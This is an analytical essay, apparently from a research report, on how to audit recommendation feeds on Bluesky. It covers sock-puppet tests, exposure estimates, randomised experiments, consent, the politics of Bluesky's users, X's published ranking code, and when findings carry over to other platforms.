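Paper Skygest would be a poor choice for this test, even though its code is public, because a puppet that followed the same accounts as a reader should get nearly the same posts whatever else it did. Recommendations on For You depend on a reader's behaviour, and researchers could vary how much of it the puppet copies. By default the feed starts from a person's 500 most recent likes. One puppet could copy all 500, another could copy 50, and a third could like 50 posts on a single topic, as a typical audit account might.

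Suppose the log shows that left-leaning readers received 12 hostile posts per hundred and right-leaning readers received 8, a gap of 4. If the single-topic puppets received 20 and 8, their gap would be in the right direction but three times the true size. If puppets with 50 copied likes came close to the true gap, auditors would know roughly how much history a puppet needs on a feed of this kind. If puppets that copied all 500 likes were still far from the true gap, that would point to a fault in the collection, such as poor timing, because the rule and the likes would be the same.

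The researchers would have to use few puppets or run them only briefly. The For You feed looks for accounts with similar likes, so it could start recommending posts to real people because puppets had liked them.

The closest precedent, *Auditing the audits*, used an imitation of Twitter. Researchers trained a model on 16.7 million tweet views that volunteers had shared through a browser extension. They used the model to rank tweets for 6,363 French accounts, then varied how many accounts each user followed and how many tweets they read per session. Auditors usually set both numbers arbitrarily, but the researchers concluded that they need to be realistic.

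They also found that the choice of average could change an audit's conclusion. Averaged across all users, the algorithm could seem to favour the mainstream right, but when they split users by politics, it favoured whatever agreed with each group. The simulation treated every session as independent, so it doesn't show how a puppet's mistakes accumulate as the algorithm reacts to them. A test on For You would include that feedback.

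### Guessed exposure against the operator's log

Researchers without logs have to guess exposure from public traces. Pal and colleagues counted people as exposed once they had interacted with a feed or one of its posts. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) uses likes, reposts, replies and quotes as signs of where people direct their attention. Pisani and colleagues estimated how many tweets each person saw from how many they had retweeted:

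tweets seen this month = a × retweets last month + b

They used the same a and b for everyone, so the formula assigns the same number of views to two people who never retweet, even if one of them reads all day.

An operator's log would show how good such guesses are, using two measures:

accuracy = guessed exposures that the log confirms ÷ all guessed exposures

coverage = logged exposures that the guess includes ÷ all logged exposures

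Suppose a feed showed someone 200 posts in a week. The person liked two of them, and also liked a third post from the feed after finding it through a friend's repost. If a researcher counts all three likes as exposure to the feed, the accuracy is 67% (two of three likes) and the coverage is 1% (two of 200 posts).

*Paper Skygest* gives partial evidence on how well likes cover what readers see. On average, readers liked less than 1% of the posts about papers that the feed showed them. The liked posts are also not a random sample of those exposures, because they come disproportionately from the top of the feed.

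No published work has measured accuracy. Operators could now calculate it, because the app's private reports show whether a like was given inside a feed or elsewhere. Greenwood and Garg did not use these reports.

Uneven coverage would do more harm than uniformly low coverage, which a researcher could correct for by scaling the guesses up. If younger readers like 2% of the posts they see and older readers 0.5%, equal exposure would look like a fourfold difference. A researcher could use a log to find which groups are affected and by how much, but not to check Pisani and colleagues' estimate of everything a person saw, because each operator sees only its own feed.

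### A randomised feed against the public record

Researchers could also run an experiment on a feed and then try to recover the result from public data alone. They have run experiments on Bluesky, but no published study appears to have tried to recover the results this way.

One experiment suggests how much the public record might miss. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes how William Brady, Eli Finkel and colleagues tested two algorithms on Bluesky before and after the 2024 US election. One favoured engagement, and the other was designed to show a more varied mix of extreme and moderate posts.

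The varied feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement-based feed, according to Northwestern University (2026). It also gave participants a more accurate idea of how acceptable toxic posts were. But the engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

According to a summary of the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content. The results rule out large changes in such engagement but not small ones. Political sectarianism rose slightly over the eight weeks, but not significantly.

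A researcher who knew which feed each participant had received, but had only public posts and likes as outcomes, would probably have concluded that the algorithms made no difference. Participants' perceptions changed without a clear change in their public behaviour. Attitudes could too, so a test of polarisation would also need to survey participants. Operators can insert survey questions into a feed, though the readers who answer may not be typical.

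An experiment with a public outcome could test whether researchers can estimate a feed's effects without random assignment. As a starting point, Greenwood and Garg used their log to compare the week after each reader's first visit to the feed with the week before, for 796 readers who were already liking posts about research. Readers liked 0.56 more posts about papers (0.33 to 0.78), and the share of their likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points. The higher share makes a general burst of activity a less likely explanation, but a new interest in research could still explain the change.

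The operators could check this by making a random half of newcomers wait a week for the feed. Suppose people on the waiting list liked 0.40 more posts about papers that week. The feed's effect would then be 0.16, and the before-and-after estimate would be 3.5 times too large. If the waiting group's likes did not rise, the before-and-after estimate would be right for this feed and this outcome.

Outsiders would have a harder task than Greenwood and Garg because they would have to use the date a user liked a feed instead of the date the user first visited it.

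The experiment must also measure the same effect as the estimate it is meant to check. Public records might show who took up a feed, but measuring the effect of taking it up requires a comparison with people who did not have it. A waiting list provides that group, whereas Spacecowboy's tests only compare versions of For You among people who already read it.

A larger trial comparing feed versions was due to run from 23 June to 23 September 2026 on Trending News, a feed from the company Graze. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists about 9,000 expected users in nine groups. Each of three ranking rules would apply to three groups, and each group's rankings would develop separately. Differences between groups with the same rule would show how much chance affects which stories rise.

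The log records the time, the reader and the posts sent in each request. The researchers also planned a "shadow" ranking, which no reader would see, for comparison. The registry entry contains no results, and its main outcomes concern attention to news posts and use of the feed, not political attitudes. Once the researchers publish, outsiders could try to reproduce the differences in likes from public records.

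### Consent and privacy

Operators' logs can show which accounts read a feed, and this is more private than anything in the public data. Liking a feed about addiction is public, but someone who only reads it may not realise that the operator can identify their account. Most operators are volunteers, and Zhou and colleagues note the concern that every additional developer who holds users' data is another point where it could leak.

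Greenwood and Garg show an explanation of their research on each reader's first five visits. Readers can opt out and keep using the feed. Otherwise, continued use counts as agreement, which is weaker consent than an opt-in. Cornell's ethics board approved the work. The researchers added the explanation several months after the launch, so their usage figures include visits from before readers had seen it. Spacecowboy's account of the For You logs and tests does not mention a consent procedure, and a university team using those logs would probably have to add one.

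Researchers could make some comparisons without seeing an operator's logs, by sending the operator their guesses about which posts users were shown and getting back only the overall accuracy and coverage. Puppets that copy real people need more care, because likes are public and the copy would create a second public record of someone's tastes. Researchers should get people's consent before copying their accounts.

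Experiments that withhold a feed or survey its readers also need consent. People who read feeds on sensitive subjects may be the most likely to refuse, so even a properly run study could have the same kind of unrepresentative sample as data donation.

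## Whether findings from Bluesky apply to other platforms

If a waiting-list experiment correctly shows that a Bluesky feed increases the number of hostile political posts newcomers see, the result holds for that feed and those readers. A larger sample on Bluesky would not establish whether the ranking algorithm of X, TikTok or YouTube has a similar effect. That depends on what caused the effect on Bluesky and whether the same cause operates on the other platform.

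### Chosen feeds and default feeds

Bluesky users find custom feeds through people they know or the app's search tool. *Paper Skygest* explains that they pin the ones they like to a bar and swipe between them. On X, the algorithmic feed is the default.

An experiment on newcomers to a custom feed measures its effect on people who went looking for it. A default feed also reaches everyone who would never have picked it:

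effect of a default feed = (share who would choose it × effect on them) + (share who would not × effect on them)

Suppose 5% of users would choose a political feed, and using it would lead them to write two more political posts a week. If making that feed the default led everyone else to write 0.2 more, the average would rise by 0.29 posts per user (0.10 + 0.19). If it led everyone else to write 0.2 fewer, the average would fall by 0.09. The experiment on newcomers would give the same result in both cases. This is a real concern because the effects in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X depended on which feed people were already using.

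Bluesky users can also leave a feed they have chosen more easily. If they find it unpleasant, they can swipe to the next one and it stops affecting them, whereas TikTok users who dislike their recommendations have to retrain the algorithm or stop using the app's main feed.

### Topical filters and engagement-trained rankers

GreenSky, the climate feed, selects posts by author and keyword, so readers get the same feed however they respond to its posts. X's algorithm instead predicts how each viewer will react to a post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to read the code X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions for each post, including whether the viewer will copy the link and how many seconds they will look at it.

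The same post describes a bonus for original posts by people the viewer follows who follow them back, which raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20. If the model predicts a 5% chance of a reply to such a post, that prediction adds 1.0 to the post's score instead of 0.25. The blog is a reasonable source for numbers in a public file, but weaker evidence of what X's servers do.

A keyword feed cannot create a feedback loop in which a user's angry replies affect which posts they see next, however long an experiment lasts. Kleppmann and colleagues, who include Bluesky's developers, objected to opaque, centrally controlled algorithms that prioritize engagement, and offered custom feeds as an alternative. An experiment that found no harm from a feed without engagement ranking would therefore be weak evidence that engagement ranking is harmless.

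A Bluesky feed with a thousand readers also gives authors little reason to change what they write. A study of even an engagement-trained feed would therefore miss the effects that ranking has by changing what authors write, unless the feed became very large.

### Public likes and private viewing

Spacecowboy's For You feed on Bluesky learns from public likes, so it learns only the tastes people are willing to show. TikTok and YouTube also learn from what people watch, which other users can't see. They might therefore learn that someone regularly watches humiliating arguments to the end, even if that person never likes one.

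X's published weights include viewing time as well. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, and a like has a weight of 0.5. A predicted 125 seconds of viewing adds as much as a like predicted with certainty (125 × 0.004 = 0.5). If people's private tastes are more hostile or more extreme than their public ones, a feed trained on likes will show them less hostile or extreme content than a feed trained on viewing would. The Bluesky dataset has no record of viewing, so it can't show whether people's private and public tastes differ in this way.

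### Who uses Bluesky

Quelle and Bovet estimated the politics of Bluesky's users up to May 2024 from the news sites they linked to, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. About 63% of the political links went to outlets left of centre, 19% to centrist outlets and 8% to outlets on the right. When the researchers averaged each user's links, 75% of users were left of centre and 5% were right of centre. Of all links, 0.14% led to sites that Media Bias/Fact Check associates with fake news, conspiracy theories or propaganda, and 150 users posted half of those.

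Nogara, Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, found almost the same split in the two months around Bluesky's public opening in February 2024. Among users who had shared at least five links to rated sites, 75% leaned left and 7% leaned right. Both teams used the same ratings and overlapping periods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

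Both estimates also leave out most of the network. In Nogara and colleagues' data, 8.7% of posts contained a link, and Media Bias/Fact Check had rated the linked site in about one in seven of those. After the opening, Japanese rose from 14% of posts to 44%, and the largest community of users who reposted one another mostly shared Japanese cartoons and art. The evidence that Bluesky leans left is strong for people who share news there, many of whom speak English or German, but not for all users.

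Nogara and colleagues report that 0.08% of all posts link to low-credibility sites. They probably mean 0.08% of posts with links, because their matching figure for high-credibility sites is 10%, and fewer than 10% of all posts contain any link. The share is very small in either case.

A left-leaning network can still divide sharply over a single issue. Quelle and Bovet trained a program to classify posts about Israel and Palestine, and found that the share of neutral posts fell from 83% to 38% around the attacks of 7 October 2023. That October, 33% of posts were pro-Israel and 29% were pro-Palestinian. In the last month of data, in spring 2024, 21% were pro-Israel and 39% were pro-Palestinian. The 30,048 users who regularly posted about the conflict formed two clusters, and people mostly followed and replied to those who agreed with them.

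### Polarisation and toxicity since the public launch

*Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) uses activity collected across the network from December 2024 to May 2025. In those months 13.5 million accounts joined, more than twice Bluesky's total a year earlier. The researchers chose ten topics and had a language model judge each user's position from up to ten posts the user wrote or reposted.

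| Topic | Larger side | Neutral | Smaller side | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Palestine | 59% pro-Palestinian | 41% | Under 1% | 0.95 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 71% pro-Ukrainian | 29% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Trump administration | 82% opposed | 17% | 1% | 0.74 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 75% in favour | 20% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Diversity programmes | 53% in favour | 27% | 20% | 0.30 |

The separation score compares how densely people repost within their own side and across sides:

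separation = (average density within sides − density between sides) ÷ (average density within sides + density between sides)

Density is the share of possible connections that exist. If 10% of possible connections exist within each side and 1% between them, the score is (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or 0.82. The formula does not include the size of each side, so 990 people cut off from 10 others can score as highly as two camps of 500. The high score for the Trump administration shows that a very small group of supporters had little contact with everyone else, not that Bluesky had two large camps. Salloum and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance in size.

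The pro-Israel side seems to have almost vanished since spring 2024. People may have left, or newcomers may now far outnumber them, but the methods also differ. Salloum and colleagues kept only posts that someone had reposted, which would remove many posts by people with few allies. They checked the language model's labels only on samples, and the model sometimes mislabeled sarcastic posts.

The study also found that a person's position on one topic did little to predict their position on another. This is only weak evidence that users think independently, because on most of the topics nearly everyone was either neutral or on the more popular side. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether people who are neutral on one topic are also neutral on another.

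The evidence on toxicity is older. Nogara and colleagues scored posts with a program called Detoxify and found low toxicity, with no detectable change after Bluesky opened to the public. In the main English-speaking political community, the median user's posts were 3.7% toxic. The medians for the Japanese and German communities were zero, but they are unreliable because Detoxify supports neither language. Toxicity also differs from hostility between parties, since an obscene joke among friends could count as toxic while a polite post calling opponents traitors might not.

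### Which measures of polarisation remain useful

Researchers could measure affective polarisation on Bluesky with a survey, because Democrats can grow colder towards Republicans without meeting any on the platform. But the result would mainly describe the left. In the X experiment, the shift in opinions came from Republicans and independents, so a similar study on Bluesky could miss such an effect because of who took part.

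A larger sample adds few supporters of the Trump administration. A random sample of 5,000 users whose stance on the administration Salloum and colleagues classified would include about 50 supporters. An experiment that split the sample into two equal groups would have about 25 supporters in each, far too few to detect a change of a few points.

Researchers can measure issue polarisation on Bluesky where both sides are present in reasonable numbers, as they were on diversity programmes. They could also study disputes within the left, which left-right scales miss. Bluesky is a poor place to measure how a feed changes contact between the main American parties, because there is so little contact between them on the platform.

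False news has the same problem. If 0.14% of links are questionable, someone who sees 100 links a day would see a questionable one about once a week. An algorithm that doubled this would have an amplification ratio of 2 but would still show only two a week. The ratio could be correct even if the effect on beliefs was too small to measure, and researchers could not use it to predict what the same algorithm would do on a platform with far more false news.

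Salloum and colleagues suggest that people with different politics may be moving to different platforms, leaving each one more politically uniform. An experiment inside Bluesky can't detect that kind of division, and could even show hostility falling on the platform while the public as a whole grew further apart.

### What Bluesky can show that closed platforms cannot

These differences matter less for studying whether choosing a feed changes what people see. Zhou and colleagues call custom feeds the first widely used "middleware" for feed recommendation, meaning software from outside developers that decides what a platform's users see. Bluesky is the closest existing example for anyone who proposes opening X or YouTube to such software.

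The developer of an alternative Bluesky app could invite a random half of new users to choose from a list of feeds and then, with everyone's consent, compare the posts that appeared on the two groups' screens. An ordinary researcher could not run this test on TikTok, which does not let outsiders supply algorithms. The comparison should include people who ignore the invitation, since offering a choice would change little for the average user if few people made one.

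Bluesky's largest algorithmic feeds also resemble its rivals' feeds more than GreenSky does. In 2023, Bluesky replaced a feed called What's Hot with Discover. Tubefilter's *Decentralized Twitter alternative Bluesky rolls out an optional Discover feed* (2023) likened Discover to TikTok's For You page and described a mix of trending posts, posts from followed accounts and posts from elsewhere in the user's social network. Kleppmann and colleagues list an algorithmic feed of popular posts as one of the two feeds users get by default. Çelebi's *Bluesky reveals 2026 roadmap prioritizing Discover feed* (2026) reported that improving Discover was a priority in the company's 2026 plans.

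The Discover feed is the best stand-in for a large platform's feed, but also one of the hardest Bluesky feeds for outsiders to study. Bluesky runs it and holds its logs, so researchers would need the company's help, much as they would at X.

Spacecowboy's For You feed is more accessible. It bases its recommendations on people with similar likes, much as the large platforms do for many of their predictions. Researchers could use its public test page to find out whether such recommendations narrow what people see. If they do, that would be relevant to X, although For You's readers have chosen the feed and X combines many more signals.

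Researchers can also build the feed they want to test. A team could copy X's published weights and train its own predictions on Bluesky users' behaviour. Brady, Finkel and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind around the 2024 election, comparing an engagement-based feed with a more varied one.

### What X's code reveals about its algorithm

Researchers need to know how X's feed works to judge how closely a Bluesky feed resembles it. According to Engadget, X is the only major social network to have published parts of its algorithm. In a November 2026 paper, Bekavac and Mayer audited the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had released in September 2025.

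They started with the finished timeline and worked backwards, tracing each decision to the program or data behind it. They set aside code that the current feed never calls. Then they sorted what remained by how much an outsider could learn about it:

| What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|
| Both the rule and its numbers | The main ranking system drops posts older than 48 hours |
| The rule, but not the numbers X uses | Thirty weights on predicted reactions, all set to zero in the release |
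| Only a request to another system | The model that predicts reactions |
| Only a name | The list of "evergreen" content, which gets extra routes into feeds |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where working code depended on something X had not released, including the ranking models and the instructions for Grok, X's language model, which labels posts as spam, violent or low quality. The parts of the system that most affect what people see were the hardest to inspect.

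X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still received the author's checkmark as an input, so paying might still have helped, but outsiders could not tell how much. An auditor who didn't check which code still ran could easily have reported the old boosts as current. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings used only by abandoned code.

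Grok can also label posts as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as a statistic that does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no released filter or score that used it. This is evidence against a simple rule that promotes one political side, but it can't rule out a political tilt that the ranking model learned from users' reactions, because that model was missing.

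The audit does not cover the rewritten system that X published in January 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added working weights on 13 August. These show which reactions X rewards, one of the audit's main questions, and make it easier to compare X with Bluesky feeds. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a viewer does not follow by 0.75 and reduces the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5%. A Bluesky experiment that varied either number would test a mechanism that X uses.

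Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how often any rule took effect or how it changed what users saw. They recommend combining code with audits of what the platform shows. Researchers do not have even this much code for TikTok and YouTube.

### When a finding would carry over

A finding from Bluesky is likely to apply to another platform if these conditions hold:

1. The comparison matches. For You against Following is similar to X's algorithmic feed against its chronological one. Reading GreenSky against not reading it has no clear equivalent on X.
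2. The cause of the effect is present on the other platform. An effect that comes from rewarding replies can carry over only to an algorithm that rewards them.
3. The experiment includes people who did not choose the feed, if the other platform's feed is a default.
4. Each group that matters is large enough for researchers to estimate the effect on it separately.
5. Bluesky has enough of the content in question, such as false news or posts from political opponents.
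6. The outcome does not depend on what people are willing to do in public.

If the fourth condition holds, researchers can adjust for differences between the user bases:

effect on the other platform = sum over groups of (group's share of that platform's users × effect on that group)

If an algorithm moved Republicans' opinions by four points and did not move Democrats', the average effect would be 0.2 points in a Bluesky sample with 95% Democrats and 5% Republicans, and two points on a platform with equal numbers. Reweighting the Bluesky sample to match the other platform assumes that Republicans on Bluesky react like Republicans elsewhere. This is doubtful because the few who join a mostly left-leaning network are probably unusual.

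People probably pay more attention to posts at the top of a list on both Bluesky and X, but TikTok shows one video at a time, so the effect there may differ. The idea that an algorithm's influence lasts through the accounts people follow could also apply to X, where follows shape the chronological feed. It applies less well to TikTok, where Mosnar and colleagues found that watching influenced recommendations more than following did.

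The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size, since small changes in ranking can greatly change how far posts spread. Researchers could test this by making the same change to a Bluesky feed and an X feed in the same weeks. They could change the X feed with a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used, and would publish their prediction for X before seeing the result. If the predictions were accurate for several different changes, it would be reasonable to give Bluesky results some weight for changes that researchers cannot test on X.
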